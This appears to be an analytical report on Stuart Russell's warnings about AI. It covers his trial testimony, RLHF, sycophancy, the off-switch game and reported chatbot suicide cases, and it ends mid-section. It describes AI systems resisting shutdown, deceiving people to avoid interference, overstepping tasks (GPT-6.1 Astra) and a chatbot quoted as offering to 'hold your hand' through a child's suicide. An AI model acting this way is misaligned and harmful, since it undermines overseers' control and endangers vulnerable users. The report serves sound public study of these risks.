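# Stuart Russell's warnings about AI, and how far documented cases support what he says about chatbots, suicide and violence

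## Who Stuart Russell is and how chatbots are made

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known academics who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). He has argued for years that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. He also says publicly that chatbots have already convinced children to kill themselves. The first claim is mostly a forecast, but the second is about events that have happened to particular people, so anyone can check it against court filings, published conversations and studies. This report examines which of Russell's claims about harm those records support.

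It helps to know first what Russell is an expert in, and how a chatbot comes to write what it writes.

### Career and public appeals

Russell studied physics at Oxford, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty. Most computer scientists know him from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig that more than 1,500 universities have used. His research covers reasoning under uncertainty, planning and inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do.

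In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a research group that works on keeping AI systems under human control. He was still its director in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). He is the founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He set out his views for general readers in the book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures.

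Russell has signed several public appeals about AI. An open letter in March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A one-sentence statement in May 2023 called for governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 130,000 people have signed it. All three appeals chiefly concern AI more powerful than what the public was using at the time, so they barely address whether the chatbots teenagers use are dangerous.

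### The Musk trial

A jury heard some, but not all, of Russell's warnings in May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable mission by turning to profit. Altman's side answered that Musk wanted to hamper a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Musk's lawyers called several experts, including one on damages, but Russell was the only one they called to speak about AI itself, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026).

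OpenAI had tried to keep Russell off the stand. At a hearing in March its lawyers accepted his academic credentials but argued that his opinions lacked scientific authority and were in the end just his personal views, Local News Matters reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers mostly disagreed. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), found him qualified to speak about AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it, and noted that he had studied the subject for nearly fifty years. She let in three of his four opinions:

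- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it carries substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction.
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all relevant kinds of mental work, despite the risks.

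She excluded, on fairly narrow grounds, the fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. Russell's report cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt those estimates as his own. An expert may not merely pass on what others have said out of court. The judge added that, so far as the opinion relied on such numbers, the danger of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

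Musk's lawyer tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), he protested that the jury should hear about scientifically accepted risks, and the judge again refused to allow talk of extinction or catastrophe. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, a reprinted Associated Press story. She acknowledged that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

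Russell testified on 4 May. He said the pursuit of AGI is in tension with safety because whoever gets there first could gain a large and growing lead, which makes slowing down look risky too. He also listed more immediate dangers, including discrimination, lost jobs and misinformation, and briefly mentioned emotional attachments to chatbots that end in psychosis for some users. He did not assess OpenAI's internal safety policies, so his testimony was about the industry and was not a finding about ChatGPT. The judge had already ruled that this gap did not make his opinions irrelevant.

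Musk's side paid Russell $5,000 an hour, for a total of roughly $250,000, or about 20% of his annual earnings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, a repost of The Verge's live coverage, instead gives a rate of $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that. Either way, it was a large sum from a man who owns a rival AI company, which is a reason to read the testimony with some care. It is a much weaker reason to doubt Russell's warnings in general, because he had published *Human Compatible* seven years earlier and signed the pause letter three years earlier.

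The trial ended on 18 May. The nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against what Russell says. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

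### What his expertise covers

The court accepted Russell as an expert on AI, and there is little reason to dispute that. But he is not an expert in psychiatry or suicide research, and he has no clinical background in why people take their own lives. The closest he came to medicine was an adjunct post in neurological surgery at the University of California, San Francisco, from 2008 to 2011, where he worked on computational physiology and on monitoring patients in intensive care.

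This matters because a sentence like "a chatbot convinced a child to kill himself" contains two claims, one about what the program wrote and one about what those words did to the child, including whether he would have died without them. Anyone can read the conversation if it survives, and a computer scientist is well placed to explain why a program would produce such text. Russell's training gives him no special insight into how the words affected the child. For the facts of a particular death he depends on court papers, families' accounts and the press, like most other people who comment on these cases. His claim could still be true, but his standing in AI adds much less weight to the second part of it than to the first.

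### How a chatbot is made

ChatGPT and the characters on Character.AI run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers begin with a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. They give it a stretch of text from a book or web page, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. After trillions of such steps, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including recipes, legal briefs, love letters and forum posts by people in despair.

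To write something new, the program picks a word according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. Most products make this choice partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

At this stage, the model may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To make it a chatbot, developers continue the same next-word training on example conversations in which an assistant answers a user well. People write these examples, or other models draft them. After this training, the model tends to continue a question with an answer.

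Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model toward the answers people rate more highly. The model writes two answers to the same request, A and B, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. They fit the scores so that they predict the raters' choices, usually with this formula:

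$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, raters should prefer each about half the time. When one leads by two points, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. The chatbot then writes many practice answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts too far from its earlier version. Without this penalty, training tends to produce odd text that scores well but that no person would like.

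RLHF rewards truth, or the user's long-term good, only as far as raters notice and prefer it. In November 2026 Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that developers train chatbots to please users, so the programs may give people the answers they want to hear even when those are wrong (Daily Baltic, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands*, 2026). That description of RLHF is roughly right but incomplete. The raters are often paid contractors, who may have written instructions to mark down flattery and falsehood. Developers also use other AI models as raters, and for mathematics and code they can reward answers that pass an automatic check.

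Developers also add safeguards, which are the training, filters and product rules meant to stop harmful answers. They train the model to decline requests for help with violence, for example, and to direct suicidal users to a crisis line. Separate filter programs scan what users write and what the model writes back. Product rules include age limits, parental controls and alerts that bring in a human reviewer. Each of these safeguards can fail. Training makes a refusal more likely but not certain, because the model generates all its text by probability. Filters can miss a real plea for help inside a piece of fiction, and an age limit does little if the company does not know how old the user is. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and users can remove their safeguards altogether. Russell also made that point to ERR, though he was worried about biological weapons.

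The model retains nothing between replies. For each reply, the software gives it the conversation so far as one text, shortened if necessary, often with the company's hidden instructions and notes from earlier chats. Late in a long conversation, most of that text may be the user's own fears and the chatbot's previous responses to them. Because the model basically works by continuing text plausibly, it has some tendency to produce more of the same, and safeguards have to counteract that.

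### Sycophancy and companion chatbots

Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. Suppose a man writes that a colleague smiled at him oddly, that he now knows the whole office is plotting against him, and that he will resign tomorrow. A sycophantic chatbot replies that his instincts are sharp and that walking away takes courage. A better one says that a smile is weak evidence, asks what else has been going on, and suggests he talk to someone he trusts before he gives up his income. Many people would enjoy the first reply more, at least in the short term. Raters who also prefer it will unintentionally train the model to give similar replies.

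A companion chatbot is one that a company sells, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or fictional character. Character.AI and Replika are well-known services that offer them. In another invented exchange, a girl has spent the evening talking to a chatbot playing a ship's captain with a name and a past. She types that she has to go and eat with her family. The captain answers that the deck will be lonely without her and asks whether she could stay a few minutes more. The reply makes sense within the story and contains nothing false or obviously harmful, but it gives her a reason to keep chatting instead of joining her family.

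A companion chatbot need not be sycophantic, since its makers can write a character who argues with the user. A general assistant such as ChatGPT becomes a companion for anyone who confides in it every night, whatever the company intended.

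## Russell's argument that advanced AI could escape human control

Russell argues that people could lose control of AI because they are bad at stating exactly what they want, while machines are getting better at achieving whatever people tell them to achieve. His argument does not require machines to become conscious or malicious. Russell (2019) develops it over several chapters of *Human Compatible*. He gave the US Senate shorter versions in July 2023, as testimony (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), and in December, for a forum on AI risk (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023).

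### Objectives that leave something out

Russell's argument begins with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build machines to pursue a fixed objective they have given them. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to checkmate as its programmer defined it, and a navigation app finds a route to the destination a driver enters. The model rests on a definition of intelligence that AI researchers borrowed from philosophy and economics: a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Russell told the senators in July that control theory, statistics and operations research work the same way, so his criticism also applies to much of twentieth-century engineering.

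Russell argues that an AI system can cause harm when its objective leaves out something people care about. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek myth who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved because his food turned to gold too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had identified the problem by 1960. In one of Russell's deliberately crude examples, a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible would drive at 180 miles per hour. If it were also told to obey the speed limit, it would swerve in and out of traffic to stay at the limit the whole way. In another example, a future system told to cure cancer quickly might give tumors to every living person, because that would be the fastest way to run medical trials.

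In all of these cases, the machine's objective leaves something out. If ruining that thing helps achieve the objective even slightly, the plan that scores best may ruin it completely. A weak machine with a bad objective does limited damage, and its owner can correct the objective and try again. Russell thinks this margin for error shrinks as machines become more capable and act on a larger scale.

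His main real-world example is social media, where the evidence is weaker than he sometimes suggests. In the book he wrote that algorithms built to maximize clicks learn to change users' preferences, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the results. He was more careful at one point in July 2023, when he told the senators that theoretical analysis and simulations suggested this kind of manipulation, that common sense pointed to polarization, and that company secrecy had prevented the large experiments that could test it. This example of the King Midas problem is still a hypothesis, though the logic of the problem is convincing.

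### Why the off switch may not help

Russell argues that people may not be able to switch off a misbehaving machine, because a machine with an objective has a reason to prevent it. As he puts it in his best-known line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, which counts for 10 points, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off on the way. The robot would average 9 points if it left the switch alone and 10 if it disabled it. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan, even though nobody has programmed the robot to fear death.

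Researchers call staying switched on an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any final objective. Acquiring money or computing power is another. Russell argues that deception can be one too, since a machine that expects people to interfere may do better by hiding its plans until they can no longer stop it.

The logician Moshe Vardi suggested preventing this by telling the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell answers that a robot with a strong enough incentive will obey the rule literally but still stop people from switching it off, for example by surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares writing such rules to writing tax law without loopholes, which governments have tried to do for thousands of years.

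But the coffee argument holds only if the robot can foresee the shutdown, knows how to prevent it, and would gain more than it loses by doing so. The robot in the example would leave the switch alone if disabling it took effort worth 2 points. So Russell has shown that almost any fixed goal gives a machine *some* reason to resist shutdown, but the strength of that reason, and whether a given machine acts on it, depend on the machine and its situation.

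### Goals that nobody chose

Large language models do not fit this description neatly, because nobody gives them an objective such as checkmate. Training on human text and raters' choices can change how a model behaves without giving it a goal that it represents and pursues.

Russell thinks this makes the problem worse, and he explained why to the senators in July 2023. People usually write with a goal, such as selling a product, winning an office or persuading someone to marry them, and that goal influences their words. A network that learns to pick the same words may therefore learn something that works like the goal, much as a model trained on several languages learns to keep them apart. He calls these learned patterns "modes". Something in a conversation activates one, and the model then tends to choose words that serve it.

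His example was Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine using an early version of GPT-4. In February 2023, Sydney told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Roose tried to talk about garden rakes and programming languages, but Sydney kept returning to its love for him. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

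The transcript fits Russell's account, but it could also come from a program that continues text plausibly. Such a program will keep producing declarations of love once a conversation is full of them, whether or not anything inside it represents an aim. When an approach fails, a model with a goal should try something else, while a model that is continuing a pattern should mostly repeat itself, and the passages Russell quoted are extremely repetitive. Russell hedged his claim, saying that language models "may be forming their own objectives" and that nobody had a way to find out what those were. The same doubt applies to any attempt to explain harm to chatbot users by hidden goals.

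### Would a machine want power?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was directing AI research at Facebook when Russell wrote the book, has often argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in, and he sees no reason why anyone would. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the people who worry are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He doesn't see why a machine that can solve problems should also want to dominate anyone.

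Russell replies with the coffee argument again. The subgoal he describes follows from having any definite objective, so it does not depend on the instinct that LeCun and Pinker say machines would lack. This seems right as a reply to those two arguments. But it assumes a machine that keeps one objective over time and plans how to reach it, and it is unclear whether a chatbot that writes an answer and stops does this. The argument fits AI agents better, since they can work on a single task for hours. Some models have also resisted shutdown in experiments, and those results bear on the dispute more directly than anything either side had written by 2019.

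Pinker's second argument is harder to dismiss. He thinks working out what people mean is part of being intelligent, so he finds it inconceivable that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would still cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Russell answers that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. Similarly, a good tax adviser knows what the legislature intended and uses the loophole anyway. Russell adds that nothing in the standard model makes a machine care about goals nobody gave it.

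On this point, events since 2019 have supported Pinker more than Russell's examples. A current chatbot asked for the fastest way to the airport will not normally advise driving at 180 miles per hour, because the model has learned from human text what people usually mean by that. The remaining worry is that a machine could recognize what people meant and still do something else. This worry is real, but narrower than the Midas story suggests.

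### Assistance games and the off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In his design, which he calls an assistance game, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, but it starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. He uses "preferences" very broadly, to include which of two complete future lives a person would choose if they could watch films of both.

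People often ask whose preferences the machine would serve, since people disagree. Russell says it could keep a separate set of predictions for each person on Earth, and notes that Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes his reply to an essayist who pressed him about people's differing values. He said the problem was "far from impossible to handle", for instance with a machine that maximizes the sum of everyone's utility. That works well enough for preventing extinction, which hardly anyone wants, but it is much less convincing when a machine has to favor one person over another, because adding up utilities is itself a disputed moral position.

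*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper that Russell co-wrote, uses a very simple model to explain why uncertainty would make a machine accept an off switch. A robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it intends and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human but does not know whether she would like the plan.

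Say the robot believes that the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Its options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is better because her decision gives the robot information it lacks. She blocks the plan in exactly the cases where it would have left her 8 worse off, which avoids an average loss of 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that waiting is strictly better than both alternatives if the human chooses rationally and the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure that she will approve. They compare the result to a standard theorem of decision theory, which says that free information never makes a rational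 decision-maker worse off on average.

People do make mistakes, however. Let *e* be the probability that she makes the wrong choice, either by blocking a good plan or by allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 8 \times e \;=\; 6 - 9.2e$$

| Human error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 2.80 | Wait |
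| 10% | 5.08 | 2.80 | Wait |
| 40% | 2.32 | 2.80 | Act |
| 50% | 1.40 | 2.80 | Act |

Acting and waiting are equally good when the human's error rate is about 35%. At 50%, her choice is random and gives the robot no information, so waiting loses half the value of acting. For the same reason, the robot would not welcome a random power failure, even though it welcomes the human's ability to switch it off.

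A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

People would sometimes want a machine to refuse to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The example is sensible but slightly alarming, because in this model the machine judges whether a person is competent to switch it off, and a machine far more capable than people might decide that adults are not competent either.

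### Whether deference survives learning

Confidence matters as well as human error, and a machine that learns will usually grow more confident. Keep the values of +10 and −8, and let *p* be the robot's probability that the plan is good. It prefers waiting to acting as long as

$$8(1-p)(1-e) > 10\,p\,e$$

The robot stops asking once it is about 88% sure if the human errs 10% of the time, and just under 99% sure if the human errs 1% of the time. It keeps deferring until it is certain only if the human never errs.

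The "problem of fully updated deference", as an entry on the website Arbital calls it, is the question of what would still make a machine accept correction after it has learned everything it can from watching people. Russell calls the question "ticklish" and gives two answers, depending on the machine's starting beliefs. If they give any probability to what a person actually wants, the machine gets closer to the truth as it grows more certain, and eventually the person has no reason to switch it off. If they rule out the truth, the machine becomes certain of something false. His example is a robot that is sure a woman values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents when she really values them at 12. However long it watches her, it ends up convinced that the answer is 25 cents and no longer asks her.

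Russell's solution is for the machine never to rule out any possible human preference, including those no designer has thought of. A robot that works hard to protect the climate, for example, should allow for the possibility that people also care about the color of the sky. But he conceded in 2019 that he knew of no working machine of this kind. Another practical difficulty is that the person holding the off switch can't tell whether a machine that is certain is also right. Either way, the machine has no remaining reason to let her decide.

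In the small model, the human also knows exactly what the plan is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which cites the Arbital entry and Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), is about the case where people see only part of the situation. Suppose the machine has seen evidence that a plan is certainly worth +10, and the human, who has not seen it, would block the plan one time in ten. Waiting for her decision is then worth 9 on average, while acting without it is worth 10. She is behaving reasonably given what she knows, but her ignorance lowers the value of waiting just as irrationality would. This will happen more often as the machine knows more that people do not.

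So the critics seem right that uncertainty produces deference only under conditions that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Russell does not claim otherwise. In July 2023 he told the senators that the technology was far from ready to be a template that regulators could require. He also described RLHF, the training from human ratings that shapes today's chatbots, as a special case of an assistance game. It is a very limited case, because the usual reward model gives each answer a single score and leaves out the uncertainty that makes the robot in the off-switch game wait.

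### GPT-6.1 Astra and proofs of safety

In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). AI researchers call this misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.

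In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time." InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, reports his complaint that people assume the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, which he considers unattainable. He said he had first used the term "alignment" for this in 2014 and now regrets it. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

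It is close to what he wrote in 2019, though it sounds like a retreat. He argued then against "putting in values" because getting them exactly right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. An assistance game depends on the machine staying unsure, so the machine does not need to be perfectly informed. The problem of fully updated deference arises when the machine stops being unsure. The Astra episode is modest evidence for the wider theory. A model may overstep its task simply because training rewarded finished work, and neither of the faults Jain described shows that the model had a lasting goal of its own or would have resisted shutdown.

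Russell does not want companies to make such decisions alone. In the same interview he criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow down AI development and called instead for mandatory government certification before release, as for passenger aircraft. His proposals to the Senate forum in December 2023 went further. Developers would at minimum have to prove that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. A system that did any of these things would have to be taken off the market.

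He also wants computers to enforce the rule. Most machines now run any program not known to be malicious, and he would have them run only programs shown to be safe. In the simplest version, the hardware would check for a cryptographic signature from an authorized producer. In the stronger version, each program would carry a mathematical proof of its safety, which the chip could verify quickly. Computer scientists already have a method for this, called proof-carrying code, though few people use it. The scheme is more feasible because only a handful of companies can make advanced chips. Russell still named such chips as his best bet against unsafe AI in a late 2025 interview by Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*.

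The proof itself is hard to produce because nobody can currently prove much about how a network with billions of adjustable numbers will behave, and Russell stresses how opaque these networks are. A proof also needs an exact statement of what it proves. A computer scientist might define self-replication in terms of files and machines, but no formula defines what counts as defaming a real person. If the definition leaves something out, a program can pass the check and still do the harm, so the safety rule can have the same King Midas problem. Russell's comparison with aircraft suggests a more achievable standard, since regulators certify airliners through analysis and long testing, without mathematical proof that they will never crash.

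### The extinction figures

Russell also tries to quantify how far AI falls short of an acceptable standard. He told Whitworth that if society accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Whitworth compared this with estimates from people who run AI companies: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

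A more dramatic figure is available to anyone who divides 10% by one in 100 million, which gives a factor of 10 million. But that calculation compares a total with a yearly rate. The executives were guessing at the chance that a catastrophe happens at all, over a period they did not state, while the limit is a chance per year. If the 10% covers the next 20 years, the yearly risk *r* satisfies

$$(1-r)^{20} = 0.9$$

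so *r* is about 0.5%, and the gap is roughly 500,000. Over a century the same 10% comes to about 0.1% a year and a gap of about 100,000. Amodei's 25% over 20 years would put the gap at 1.4 million. Russell's own range is what a yearly risk of 0.1% gives against his two limits, so he may have made a conversion like this before speaking to Whitworth.

Correcting the arithmetic barely weakens his conclusion. If the total risk over 20 years were only 0.01%, a thousand times lower than Pichai's figure, the yearly risk would still be about 500 times Russell's looser limit. The inputs are a bigger problem. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts, but there are no comparable data for human extinction. Amodei was answering a question about catastrophic harm, which is broader than extinction. Russell also took these figures from other people, and at the Musk trial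 he did not adopt such figures as his own.

Estimates from outside the companies vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a tournament held in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. Amodei's figure is more than 60 times the 0.38% estimate. But even 0.38%, spread over 78 years, is an annual risk roughly 5,000 times Russell's looser limit. Anyone who rejects his conclusion therefore has to argue either that the forecasters greatly overestimated the risk or that his limit is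 far too strict.

### The plateau forecast

Russell worries about advanced AI but has been skeptical about language models. In July 2023 he told senators that more data and computing power were unlikely by themselves to produce AGI, and that by many reports high-quality text was running out. He thought the missing pieces were a consistent internal model of the world, a cumulative way of learning and making discoveries, and the ability to plan over long periods. He said that language models still could not reliably add large numbers, and that nobody had even the beginning of an idea how one could match a feat like LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves.

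By late 2025 he was bolder, telling Whitworth that "we may have reached pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up all the good text. He had just been marking student papers, and a couple that he believed AI had written were "word salad". He gave the AI investment bubble a 75% chance of bursting and hoped that this would bring a decade of respite to redirect the technology.

AI progress did not plateau. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd recalled predicting that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. They reached 94% by September. As an example of a long task, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) by Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision.

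His 2023 claim was narrower and has held up better. He doubted that scale *alone* would be enough, and developers did not rely on scale alone. They also trained models on problems with answers that a computer can check, had them write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and gave them tools. These methods made the shortage of text matter much less than he expected. Models may still lack some of what he said was missing. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

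Russell had forecast language technology better in an earlier essay for BBVA OpenMind, written years before ChatGPT. He expected that within a decade systems would answer questions about the sum total of human knowledge. He had also given the senators a good reason to distrust predictions of a standstill. He told them that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, though two years later he more or less made that bet himself. His example was Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

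## What Russell has said about chatbots and harm

Russell has become blunter about what chatbots do to their users. In 2023 he warned that they could give dangerous advice and that many people were relying on them emotionally. By early 2026 he was saying that AI systems had convinced some people's children to kill themselves. The 2023 warnings are in his own writing, but most of the later remarks come from short clips or other people's reports, so their exact wording is less certain.

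### The Senate testimony of July 2023

In footnoted testimony that he wrote himself, Russell told the senators that without RLHF, ChatGPT would be prone to "advising people how to commit suicide", making racist remarks and helping to develop bioweapons. He wrote that RLHF reduces how often it gives such answers, "although not to zero".

This claim concerns facilitation, which means giving practical help with an act. Encouragement means urging or approving the act, and failure to discourage means not opposing it. These are separate findings, because a chatbot can refuse to discuss methods of suicide and still tell a suicidal user that the decision makes sense.

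Russell's claim is almost certainly right, since RLHF only makes some answers less probable. Even a low rate can mean many harmful answers when a product is very widely used. If a million people at risk of suicide confided in a chatbot and it gave one in a thousand of them a dangerous reply, a thousand people would receive one.

OpenAI's safety criteria already included refusing questions about methods of self-harm, but Russell pointed out that its systems still made mistakes. The company advised people to avoid high-stakes uses, which he thought put the burden on the user. He had been harsher in an interview for Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, where he said that companies blame the victim when they advise users to avoid prompts that produce harmful answers. The interview was recorded in spring 2023 and released that August.

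But suicide doesn't seem to have been one of his main concerns at the time. He mentioned no death linked to a chatbot in his testimony. He told the senators that systems that defame real people or give guidance on biological and chemical weapons should not stay on the market, but he did not say this about systems that give advice on suicide.

He also wrote that millions of people had been "seduced into relying on LLMs [large language models] as their primary emotional contact". He added that this left them vulnerable to software updates that damaged the imagined relationship. His only source was a February 2023 news story by James Purtill of Australia's ABC, about Replika users who fell in love with their chatbots and then lost them. Such a story can show that some people become this attached, but it is weak support for "millions". Even if a companion service has millions of accounts, it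 may not be the main emotional contact of most people who opened one.

### The Diary of a CEO interview of December 2025

Steven Bartlett released a two-hour interview with Russell on his podcast *The Diary of a CEO* on 4 December 2025. Russell talked about chatbots while arguing against humanoid robots, which he thinks people will mistake for beings with feelings and moral rights. The wording below comes from *Stuart Russell on Humanoid Robots* by Nick R.J. (2025), a listener who lightly edited the passage for clarity.

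Russell said that chatbots are in theory supposed to tell users they have no feelings, but fail to do so "all the time" and instead claim to be conscious or in love with the user. Because a chatbot uses fluent language and calls itself "I", people begin to think of it as a person and become attached to it. "They become psychologically dependent," he said, and some "even allow these systems to tell them what to do".

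The last step matters most for the suicide cases, because someone who is fond of a chatbot but ignores its advice is in much less danger than someone who obeys it. Russell said he saw this happen every day, but he gave no figures in the passage and did not explain how he came to see it, so his claim is best read as an expert's impression.

He may also have discussed suicide elsewhere in the interview. Podcasts Distilled's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) lists 17 topics from the episode, and suicide is not among them. The time-stamped summary in Spoken Goods' *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) doesn't mention suicide either, but it also leaves out the remarks about chatbots, so it is weak evidence that he didn't discuss suicide.

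### The Munich talk of January 2026

Six weeks later Russell spoke at DLD, an innovation conference that the German media company Burda hosts every year in Munich. The conference ran from 15 to 17 January, according to DLD's speaker page, *Stuart Russell*. Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* interviewed him on stage, and DLD posted a video of the session as *How Not to Destroy the World With AI* (2026).

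The account of Russell's remarks on suicide comes from *Germansplaining*, a column in The New World whose writer also works for Burda. According to the column, Russell cited transcripts in which an AI system knew that a child was suicidal and offered to keep the child company while they did it, when it should have suggested a therapist. The column quotes the chatbot as writing, "I'm with you. I will hold your hand as this happens".

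This quotation passed from a chat log to Russell and then to the columnist, and either of them may have shortened or reworded it. Parts of the column closely match his earlier language. It describes training as telling a model "good dog" or "bad dog" and calls the method porous, and he had used "bad dog" on Radio Davos and "highly porous" in his Senate testimony. But the column gives the accepted yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown as one in a million, ten times the figure he had recently given Whitworth. Either he used a different number in Munich or the columnist got it wrong. The chatbot quotation is therefore worth checking against published conversations but shouldn't be treated as an exact transcript.

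The columnist also does not name the child, the chatbot or the company, or say whether the child died. If the quotation is accurate, the chatbot failed to discourage suicide, and most readers would probably say it encouraged suicide too. The quotation does not show that the chatbot gave the child the idea, since by this account the child was already suicidal.

### The NDTV clip, probably from February 2026

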